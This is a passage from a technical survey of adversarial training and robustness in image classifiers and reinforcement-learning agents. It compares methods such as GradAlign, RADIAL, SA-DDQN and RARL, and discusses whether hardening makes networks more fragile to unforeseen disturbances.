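Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, addresses the collapse more directly by penalizing low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at every attack size they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain one-step training. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation by dropping the alignment penalty and keeping only the random noise, which they added to the image.

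Researchers still disagree about how best to describe the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response. They repair collapsed networks with methods from backdoor removal, such as retraining or reinitialising some of the weights.

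Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on undisturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Accuracy under the ten-step attack dropped by about 70% or more along the way, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, so it was a poor guide to whether the network was robust.

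Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under a ten-step attack after each epoch and, if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best, reset the weights to their running average. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this rule and in none of four with it. Accuracy with the rule averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack, the set of varied attacks that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses as a standard test. That matches the best multi-step result that Pan lists from Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), with roughly half the training compute.

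Four runs are too few to show that the problem is gone, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain one-step training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Even so, trainers can now usually avoid catastrophic overfitting if they test with a strong enough attack. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, so that attack is too weak to detect it.

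### Too few examples

Adversarial training can also backfire when the training attack is as strong as possible but there are few training examples. The network can then perform worse under that attack than a network that was never trained against it.

Suppose a classifier has one reliable feature and 10,000 features that contain only random noise of variance 0.025. The reliable feature is always $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The attack moves it by 0.5 towards the wrong class, as if something partly covered the object in a photograph. Training finds the linear boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

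With only 100 examples, some combination of the noise features will separate the classes by chance, with a margin of about $\sqrt{0.025 \times 10{,}000/100} \approx 1.58$. The classifier gets the widest overall margin by weighting the reliable feature and this chance combination in proportion to their margins. In ordinary training that ratio is 1 to 1.58. In adversarial training the attack halves the reliable feature's margin, so the ratio is 0.5 to 1.58 and the classifier relies more on the chance combination.

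Those patterns are worthless on new examples. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on new examples under the attack, in per cent.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84.1 | 69.1 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| 400 | almost 100 | 97.7 |

With more than about 20,000 examples, no combination of the noise features separates the classes any longer, so both classifiers use only the reliable feature and withstand the attack every time. The harm therefore comes from combining an attack that weakens the reliable feature with too few examples to rule out the noise features. An attack that also disturbed the noise features could make the classifier rely on them less.

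### From one type of attack to another

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies networks hardened against five types of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three were the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The others were elastic attacks, which warp the image, and JPEG attacks, which alter it in the compressed form used by JPEG files. The researchers tested the hardened networks against all 32 attacks, which covered six or seven strengths of each type.

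Training against strong elastic (warping) attacks generally made networks better at resisting those attacks but worse under all the others. The comparison appears to be with networks trained against weaker elastic attacks, so it shows that strengthening this training did net harm, but not that the networks ended up worse than those with no training against attacks. Training against ℓ2 attacks carried over better than training against ℓ∞ attacks, giving slightly less protection against ℓ∞ attacks but more against every other type.

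The same group then built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"), a benchmark described in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). It tests networks against ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks, as well as fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image in striped patterns. In the fog and snow attacks, an algorithm adjusts the simulated weather to mislead the network, so they are harder to withstand than the random fog in ordinary corruption tests.

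A network's score for each attack is its summed accuracy at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy that networks trained on that attack achieved. The researchers adversarially trained 48 networks, and the table shows some of the results. Attack sizes are on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Training | Undisturbed accuracy, % | Score under ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score under six unforeseen attacks |
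|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Compared with ordinary training, protection carried over in every row. Even the most heavily hardened ℓ∞ network scored more than twice as high as the ordinary one under attacks it was not trained on. This is strong evidence against the general claim that hardening makes a network more fragile to unexpected disturbances.

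But carry-over peaked when the training attacks were moderately strong. Increasing the ℓ∞ training attack from size 4 to size 16 raised the score under ℓ∞ attacks by 17 points but lowered the mean score under unforeseen attacks by about 5. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this decline. A general loss of accuracy does not fully explain it. The network trained on the largest ℓ2 attacks was even less accurate on undisturbed images than the ℓ∞ network trained at size 32, yet it scored almost 19 points higher under unforeseen attacks.

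The average also hides differences between attacks. ℓ2 training improved scores substantially under every unforeseen attack except fog, which fits the weakness to fog and low contrast that adversarial training can cause. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice as much computing as ℓ2 training alone but raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. A later version of the paper, with eighteen new attacks, likewise found that the usual measures of robustness do not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that other training strategies beat the standard ones.

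### A survey of 706 hardened networks

Those experiments used one training procedure and mostly one network design. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 hardened networks that differed widely in design and training. They tested the networks on 23 image shifts, including fog, blur, noise and newly collected photographs, and against six attacks absent from training. They also applied the attack from training to the shifted images, so each network faced an expected attack and an unexpected change in the image at the same time.

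The table shows the average fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with the conditions the networks had trained for.

| Networks trained on | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attacks | 27 | 22 |

These large drops show that much of the protection fails to carry over. They are not evidence of net harm, because each compares a network with itself, and an unhardened network would have almost no accuracy under attack to begin with.

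Li, Wang and colleagues found that robustness under expected conditions strongly predicted robustness under many of the shifts. The networks that were most robust to the expected attack also lost the most percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best network's accuracy fell by about 31 points, from 70.7% under the expected attack to an average of 40.1% under the two kinds of shift. A network trained with Wong and colleagues' one-step method fell by about 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.0%. The larger drop doesn't show that better hardening causes fragility, because the best network was still 15 points more accurate after the shift and both kept nearly the same share of their accuracy, 57% and 58%.

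The exceptions matter when choosing between methods. One training method, HAT, fell from 22nd under the expected attack to 57th after the shifts. When its images contained Gaussian noise, its accuracy under attack fell by 46 points, compared with an average of 9. Another method, HE, rose from 70th to 3rd because its accuracy under unforeseen attacks was 46%, compared with 36% for the network that ranked first under the expected attack. Robustness to attacks limited by an ℓp size was also a poor predictor of robustness to other kinds, such as changes of colour or small distortions of shape.

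Li, Wang and colleagues used the overall trend to predict that existing methods would not exceed 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet images, even if networks became much better at resisting the expected attack. Extra data, larger networks and data augmentation did little to improve on the trend, although a few adversarial training methods showed promise.

### Varied changes and a single kind of noise

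Augmentation alters training images at random. It usually protects against attacks much less than adversarial training does, but it reduces accuracy on undisturbed images only slightly. Kang and colleagues used ImageNet-UA to compare several kinds of augmentation. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to small areas of an image. Stylized ImageNet redraws images in different artistic styles to discourage networks from relying on texture. AugMix applies several simple, randomly chosen transformations and blends the results, without adding noise.

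| ResNet-50 trained with | Undisturbed accuracy, % | ℓ1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.2 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 94.6 | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| AugMix | 95.1 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

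AugMix helped against five of the six attacks in this table and roughly doubled the scores under fog, snow and Gabor noise. None of the methods helped against the JPEG attack. Patch Gaussian helped against fog but lowered the score under snow by 1.4 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

AugMix probably has an advantage because a single kind of noise always damages the same cues, so a network can adapt by relying on the others. When the transformations vary, each cue is unreliable in some images and useful in others, so the network does best by learning to use several. The scores fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Domain randomisation applies the same idea to simulated robots.

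On this account, whether protection carries over depends on how many different cues the training disturbs, rather than how many disturbances it includes. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training gained almost nothing, perhaps because both penalise similar cues. Matching a disturbance's spatial frequencies is not enough either. Yin and colleagues tried to protect a network against fog this way and failed.

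Varied data can have a similar effect to varied augmentation. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* cites evidence that CLIP, a model known for coping well with unfamiliar images, is robust mainly because its training data is diverse. The quantity of data seems to help less than its diversity. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mean score from 13.4 to 19.0, a smaller gain than AugMix achieved without new images.

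Varied training still leaves gaps where it includes nothing relevant to a disturbance. In *OODRobustBench*, some adversarially trained networks that used advanced augmentations such as AutoAugment lost an unusually large amount of robustness on noisy images, though less than HAT did. So the same augmentation can close one gap, as AutoAugment did for fog, while another remains or even widens.

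## Game-playing agents trained against altered observations

A game-playing agent's mistakes, unlike an image classifier's, affect what happens next. Researchers often study altered observations in Atari video games, where the agent receives the screen as a grid of pixels and chooses a joystick move. One of these studies provides some of the most direct evidence for the engineers' thesis in learned agents. The performance of an agent trained to withstand tiny changes to its pixels collapsed when the screen became slightly brighter, while an ordinary agent played almost as well as before.

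### Acting on a false picture of the game

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call the problem a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. At each step, an adversary sees the game's true state $s$ and shows the agent a false state $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted alternatives. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the game continues from $s$. The adversary cannot change the game itself, so changes to the game's physics are a separate problem.

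Under the most damaging adversary, the total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi(a\mid\hat{s})$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes $\hat{s}$, $p$ is the probability that the game moves to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward for that step. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

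Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the adversary can make any state look like any other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best ordinary policy gets a total reward of 100, but the adversary can reduce this to 0 by making it choose the wrong action every time. A policy that picks actions at random gets 50 with or without the adversary, because its choices don't depend on its observations. Always taking the first action gets 100 from two of the starting states and 0 from the third. No policy is best from every starting state against this adversary, so a designer has to decide which states matter most.

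Zhang and colleagues also prove that the adversary can reduce the agent's total reward by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the agent's action probabilities. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, that constant is 19,802, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, the change in probabilities is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if the adversary can never change the action. Training therefore tries to keep the action the same. This is a substitute for solving the full problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that Zhang and colleagues gave no explicit algorithm for doing that.

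### Keeping the best action ahead

The Atari agents in these studies mostly use a Q-network, which estimates the total reward $Q(s,a)$ that will follow each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. SA-DDQN, the hardened version by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*(s)} Q_\theta(\hat{s},a) - Q_\theta(\hat{s},a^*(s)),\; -c\Big\}$$

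Here $a^*(s)$ is the action the agent prefers on the true screen, and $c$ is a small positive number. The penalty reaches its minimum when that action beats every alternative by at least $c$ on every permitted version of the screen. In the Atari experiments, the adversary could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the full brightness range, or one grey level. The trainers estimated the worst case with either a multi-step attack or a calculated upper limit on the damage any permitted change could do.

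Simply attacking half the training frames worked badly. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the resulting agent averaged 10.1 without an attack and −21 when attacked.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed another method, RADIAL. It replaces each pixel with the range of values that the attack could give it, then calculates the range that each layer of the network could produce. The result is a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ for the value of each action. These limits are safe but often wider than necessary. RADIAL then penalises overlap between the range of the chosen action $a$ and that of each alternative $y$:

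$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y D_y \cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_y\big)\Big], \qquad D_y = \max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen action has a value of 10, which an attack could lower to 8. An alternative with a value of 4, which an attack could raise to 6, has $D_y = 6$ and adds $6 \times (6 - 8 + 3) = 6$ to the loss. An alternative with a value of 9.5, which an attack could raise to 11.5, overlaps far more with the chosen action's range but adds only $0.5 \times (11.5 - 8 + 0.25) \approx 1.9$. Training therefore puts more weight on preventing mistakes that lose a lot of value than on preventing confusion between moves that are almost equally good.

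The table shows the agents' average scores under a ten-step attack, as reported by Oikarinen and colleagues. Both hardened agents were trained only against changes of one grey level.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DDQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
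| Freeway | Ordinary | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DDQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Pong | Ordinary | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DDQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DDQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Hardening only slightly reduced these agents' performance, and much of the protection carried over to stronger attacks of the same kind. But how fragile an unhardened agent is depends partly on its design. An unhardened agent trained with another algorithm, A3C, on a slightly different network scored 1,109 in BankHeist without an attack and 1,103 under the one-level attack.

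### What the certificates cover

The same range calculations can prove that no permitted change would alter the agent's action on a particular frame. Zhang and colleagues could prove this for 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent kept its full score under their attacks even though more than half its actions lacked such a proof, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean that an attack will succeed.

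A certificate covers one frame, one agent and changes of at most one grey level per pixel. It guarantees that the action stays the same, whether or not the action is good. If every action in a recorded game has a certificate, as in Pong, changes within that limit cannot alter the game's score either. Zhang and colleagues explain that the total reward cannot be guaranteed this way in most tasks because the environments are too complex. A certificate also does not extend to new frames, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the field's usual term "certified defense".

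The certified range covers a screen that is uniformly brighter by at most one grey level. Oikarinen and colleagues list this narrow range as an important limitation of their method and leave changes in brightness and contrast to future work.

### Brighter, blurred and tilted screens

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested hardened Atari agents on those changes and several others. Brightness and contrast changes replaced each pixel value $s$ with $\alpha s + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The other disturbances blurred the screen, rotated it, shifted it by a pixel or two, changed its perspective, or added compression artefacts. None of them used information about the agent.

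Korkmaz measured the damage with an *impact* score, averaged over ten runs:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{score without disturbance} - \text{score with disturbance}}{\text{score without disturbance} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

An impact of 0 means the disturbance did no harm, and 1 means it reduced the agent to the lowest possible score. Impact measures each agent's drop from its own undisturbed score, so a small difference in impact between two agents doesn't show which scored higher.

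Ordinary agents were extremely fragile. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction, 0.985. Korkmaz also estimated how different the altered screens would look to a person, using a measure based on the internal activity of image-recognition networks. In Pong, a change of perspective did as much damage as a tailored attack but was far less visible by this measure (0.014 against 0.613). Korkmaz argues from such results that a limit on the change to each pixel is a poor definition of an imperceptible change.

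The comparison with hardened agents covers BankHeist and Pong, with the same disturbances at the same strengths. The table gives the impact scores.

| Disturbance | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
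| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust agents than these hardening methods do, but this table does not support that conclusion. In its 24 comparisons between a hardened agent and an ordinary one, the disturbance had more impact on the hardened agent in 11, less in eight and the same in five. The hardened agent was never worse by more than 0.04, but it was sometimes better by a large margin, above all in BankHeist, where blur hardly affected SA-DDQN but ruined the ordinary agent's performance.

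The table could not have shown much net harm from hardening, because every disturbance already had an impact of at least 0.96 on the ordinary agent, leaving a hardened agent almost no room to do worse. Korkmaz chose the disturbances' strengths for their effect on ordinary agents and notes that they were not optimised to affect hardened ones.

### Intermediate strengths

The evidence for net harm comes from a further test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. The hardened agent did worse than the ordinary one across a wide range of strengths. In the clearest case, brightness, values of $\beta$ from 3.1 to 20 had an impact close to 1 on the hardened agent and a negligible impact on the ordinary one. This would be net harm in the strict sense, because the hardened agent is close to the lowest possible score while the ordinary one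 plays almost normally.

If $\beta$ is in grey levels out of 255, as its values in the other tests suggest, these shifts are about 3 to 20 times as large as the changes the agent trained against. The lower end of that range would then be hard to reconcile with the scores that Oikarinen and colleagues report. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to five levels could brighten the whole screen by four. Yet under five-level attacks, RADIAL kept a perfect score in Pong, and both hardened agents kept nearly nine-tenths or more of their scores in BankHeist and Freeway.

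Several things could explain the disagreement. Some hardened agents are much weaker than others. SA-DDQN, for example, collapsed in Pong and RoadRunner under the five-level attack. Korkmaz's agents may also have differed from those in the earlier tests. Or the earlier attack may have missed a damaging change in brightness, since it was designed only to change the agent's action, not to find the change that lowers the score most. Oikarinen and colleagues consider that attack weak, partly because it sometimes raised an agent's score. Korkmaz does not specify in the caption or text which game or hardening method the brightness test used, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

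### Did hardening create the weakness or leave it behind?

Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the lowest spatial frequency of an image, so the brightness result fits the explanation that hardened classifiers rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. The blur results fit it too, since blur removes fine detail and the hardened agents did better in three of the four comparisons. Compression also removes fine detail, but hardening brought no consistent advantage there.

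In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) had already compared SA-DDQN agents with ordinary ones in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, searching for the smallest change to the screen that would make each agent choose another action. These changes lay more in the low frequencies for the hardened SA-DDQN agents than for the ordinary ones.

That alone doesn't show that hardening made the agents more sensitive to low frequencies. If training removed a weakness to fine detail but left a weakness to broad patterns untouched, the smallest successful change would also move to lower frequencies. The protection would then have failed to carry over to broad patterns, but training would have done no net harm. The brightness test can distinguish the two cases because it compares the scores of hardened and ordinary agents under the same disturbance.

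Korkmaz also reports that altering frames by less than one grey level changed the hardened agents' actions, and describes this as overcoming the certified defence. Alterations that small cannot change an action that has a valid certificate. In RoadRunner, more than half the actions in the original tests had no certificate, so the findings do not conflict. In Freeway, Zhang and colleagues had certified every action, so the findings are compatible only if Korkmaz's agent or frames differed from theirs.

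Two further studies by Korkmaz seem to differ on where the weaknesses lie. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) reports that hardened agents share sensitive directions with ordinary ones. A *sensitive direction* is a pattern of pixel changes that sharply lowers the agent's reward even when the changes are small, although random changes of the same size have little effect. This suggests that hardening left some old weaknesses in place.

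Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculated which change to each frame would disturb the agent's choice of action fastest, and combined the results from ten episodes into a single map of sensitive pixels. In SA-DDQN agents, the sensitivity was concentrated in a few areas, different from the sensitive areas in ordinary agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it also varied much more from frame to frame. An agent like this could be stable on most frames and unstable on a few, and an average over frames would hide that. But these measurements describe how very small changes affect the agent's preferences, not how many points the agent would lose if the screen became brighter or the picture tilted.

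### New levels and newer agents

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether hardening makes an agent worse at unfamiliar versions of a game. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game in ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, then tested them on other levels. This table shows the average scores.

| Game | Agent | Training levels | New levels | New levels, five-level attack |
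|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Ordinary | 30.2 | 26.1 | 8.5 |
| | RADIAL | 28.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun | Ordinary | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| | RADIAL | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper | Ordinary | 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| | RADIAL | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Hardening the agents lowered their scores on the training levels in all three games. On new levels without an attack, it made no difference in FruitBot or CoinRun, and the small loss in Jumper could be due to chance. When the agents were attacked on new levels, hardening still protected them.

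Later methods have tried to harden agents with less loss of ordinary performance. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) found that RADIAL's ordinary scores fell markedly when it trained against larger changes to observations. The paper's own method, CAR-DQN, kept better scores both with and without an attack.

Hardening an agent can still greatly reduce its normal performance. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) hardened an agent that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from 17 measurements of its state. Without an attack, the hardened agent scored 5,881 and the ordinary one 10,985. Under the most damaging attack on each, the hardened agent scored 3,584 and the ordinary one −51. Random noise lowered the hardened agent's score by only 83 points, to 5,798, but the ordinary agent still scored higher,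 at 6,411. The hardened agent's lower score under noise reflects a general loss of performance, with no sign of a new weakness.

Agents without this kind of hardening also fail under small or unfamiliar changes. *Physical Atari* (2026) trained agents to play through a robot that operates a game controller, then moved them to a second, identically built robot and controller, where they did worse in every game tested. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that controlled a simulated robot hand from camera images. Two of the training methods lost almost all their performance under changes in colour and background but kept more of it when the camera moved. No method held up best against every change, and none was adversarial training.

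A brief search found no independent replication or rebuttal of Korkmaz's 2023 comparison, and no test of its brightness result on hardened agents from 2025 or 2026. The evidence for net harm in Atari agents therefore comes from one author and covers two hardening methods from 2020, applied to small Q-networks of a mid-2010s design. Korkmaz also did not test an agent trained on varied brightness, blur and rotation, so the study cannot show how much better the same training effort would have worked if spread over many disturbances.

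## Agents trained across varied physics and environments

The attacks on Atari agents changed what the agents observed but not the games. A robot may also face changes in its environment, such as a heavier load or a more slippery floor. Trainers can prepare it for the worst such change or for the average one. In most of the experiments below, either kind of training also helped with some changes not included in training, although the theory does not guarantee this.

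### The worst case and the average

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a *Markov decision process*. The current state $s$ and the agent's action $a$ determine the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces $P$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition rules, which serves as the perturbation set. As Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) explain in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is to find the policy with the best return in the worst environment in the set:

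$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is again the discount. Domain randomisation instead maximises the average return over a distribution $\mu$ of environments that the trainers choose:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Training for the average case and training for the worst case can lead to different choices. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which uses 10 units of energy, or 30 in wind, or route B, which always uses 15. If wind blows one day in ten, route A uses 12 units on average, so a robot trained on the average takes A. A robot trained for the worst case takes B, because it never uses more than 15 units. Route B would have the lower average only if wind blew more than one day in four.

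Now suppose there is a flood that nobody planned for, and the flooded route costs 200.

| Route | Calm | Wind | Flood on A | Flood on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best on average) | 10 | 30 | 200 | 10 |
| B (best in the worst case) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 200 |

If B floods, the hardened robot incurs a penalty of 200 and the ordinary one a penalty of 10, so hardening does net harm. If A floods, hardening spares the robot a severe loss. The worst-case rule compares the routes only in calm weather and wind, so it cannot be used to predict which robot a flood will harm.

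How the expected and unexpected disturbances are related can determine whether training makes an agent more fragile. If a valley shelters route B from the wind, B is probably also more likely to flood, so training an agent to withstand wind will tend to make floods more harmful to it. If the unexpected disturbance is instead a gale that raises the cost of route A to 60, training against ordinary wind also helps against the gale. Whether a real agent suffers net harm therefore depends on whether the behaviour that protects it from expected disturbances also exposes it to others.

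### Training against an opponent that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two agents together to prepare one of them for worst-case disturbances. The protagonist controls a simulated robot, while the adversary pushes on the robot's body and earns reward when the protagonist loses it. Training alternates between improving the protagonist against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed protagonist. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could overfit to its particular pushes.

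The method, RARL, borrows from H-infinity control the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles an extra force on the robot's foot against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues therefore hoped that an agent trained against well-aimed pushes would cope with changes in mass and friction that nobody had listed in advance.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained simulated robots at standard mass and friction while an adversary pushed on them, then varied mass and friction in the tests. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without an adversary. On HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the RARL policies earned significantly more reward than the baseline at most combinations of mass and friction. The robustness therefore carried over to disturbances that were absent from training. On Hopper, these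 were not especially similar to the training disturbances, because the adversary could push only on the robot's foot, while the test changed the mass of its torso.

Part of RARL's advantage may come from a general improvement in performance. Even without disturbances, average reward over 50 training runs was higher with RARL in all four tasks that Pinto and colleagues plotted. On HalfCheetah, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 and the best baseline policy scored 5,093, although on Hopper the two were almost equal (3,590 for RARL and 3,614 for the baseline). Unlike the adversarially trained image classifiers, these robots lost little or no ordinary performance.

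RARL doesn't guarantee good performance even against the pushes it trains on. The most robust policy is at the Nash equilibrium of the contest between the two agents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that this equilibrium is typically difficult to find with neural networks. A RARL agent that fails under a push may not have finished learning to resist it.

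Herremans and colleagues found similar carry-over in 2026 without further training. Their agent has already learned a model that predicts the result of each action, and a planner uses this model to look several steps ahead before the agent acts. The planner shifts each predicted state a limited distance in the direction that looks worst for the agent, then picks the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. The perturbation set therefore contains small shifts in the robot's state in any direction.

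They tested the planner on Hopper with changes in torso mass and friction, which they copied from Pinto and colleagues to avoid choosing favourable tests. They also tested it on Reacher, a simulated arm, with changes in damping and gearing. Every disturbance reduced the hardened agent's performance less than the unmodified agent's. Both agents had the same trained networks, so the planning must explain the difference. Often only the pessimistic shifts helped, but on Reacher ordinary planning also helped considerably.

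The learned model is unreliable in states unlike those it learned from, and the pessimistic shifts can take the planner into such states. The full method therefore trains several copies of the model and stops looking ahead when their predictions differ. Without this check, the hardened Reacher agent did worse than the unmodified one, so planning for imagined disturbances can hurt an agent if its model of them is wrong.

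### When the perturbation set is too wide

A designer might respond to the flood by adding floods on either route to the perturbation set. Both routes then have a worst case of 200. If the robot can also stay at the depot, at a cost of 50 for the missed delivery, it will stay there every day under the worst-case rule. Yet if each route floods only one day in a thousand, route A costs 12.2 on average.

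*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same over-caution in a small grid world with one goal and several squares that end the game with a penalty. An ordinary planner heads for the goal, but a worst-case planner with a fairly large perturbation set avoids the path to it altogether. The worst-case planner fails at its task even when nothing goes wrong, so unexpected disturbances are not the cause of this harm.

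A common mathematical shortcut makes over-caution more likely. To keep the worst case computable, researchers usually assume that the adversary can choose a separate disturbance for every combination of state and action. Suppose a robot can follow route A, which takes 10 minutes without wind. Wind adds 10 minutes to the half of the route where it blows, and it can blow on only one half on any given day, so the true worst case is 20 minutes. Under the shortcut, the adversary can put wind on both halves, which raises the worst case to 30. The robot would then prefer a detour that always takes 25 minutes, even though route A never takes more than 20.

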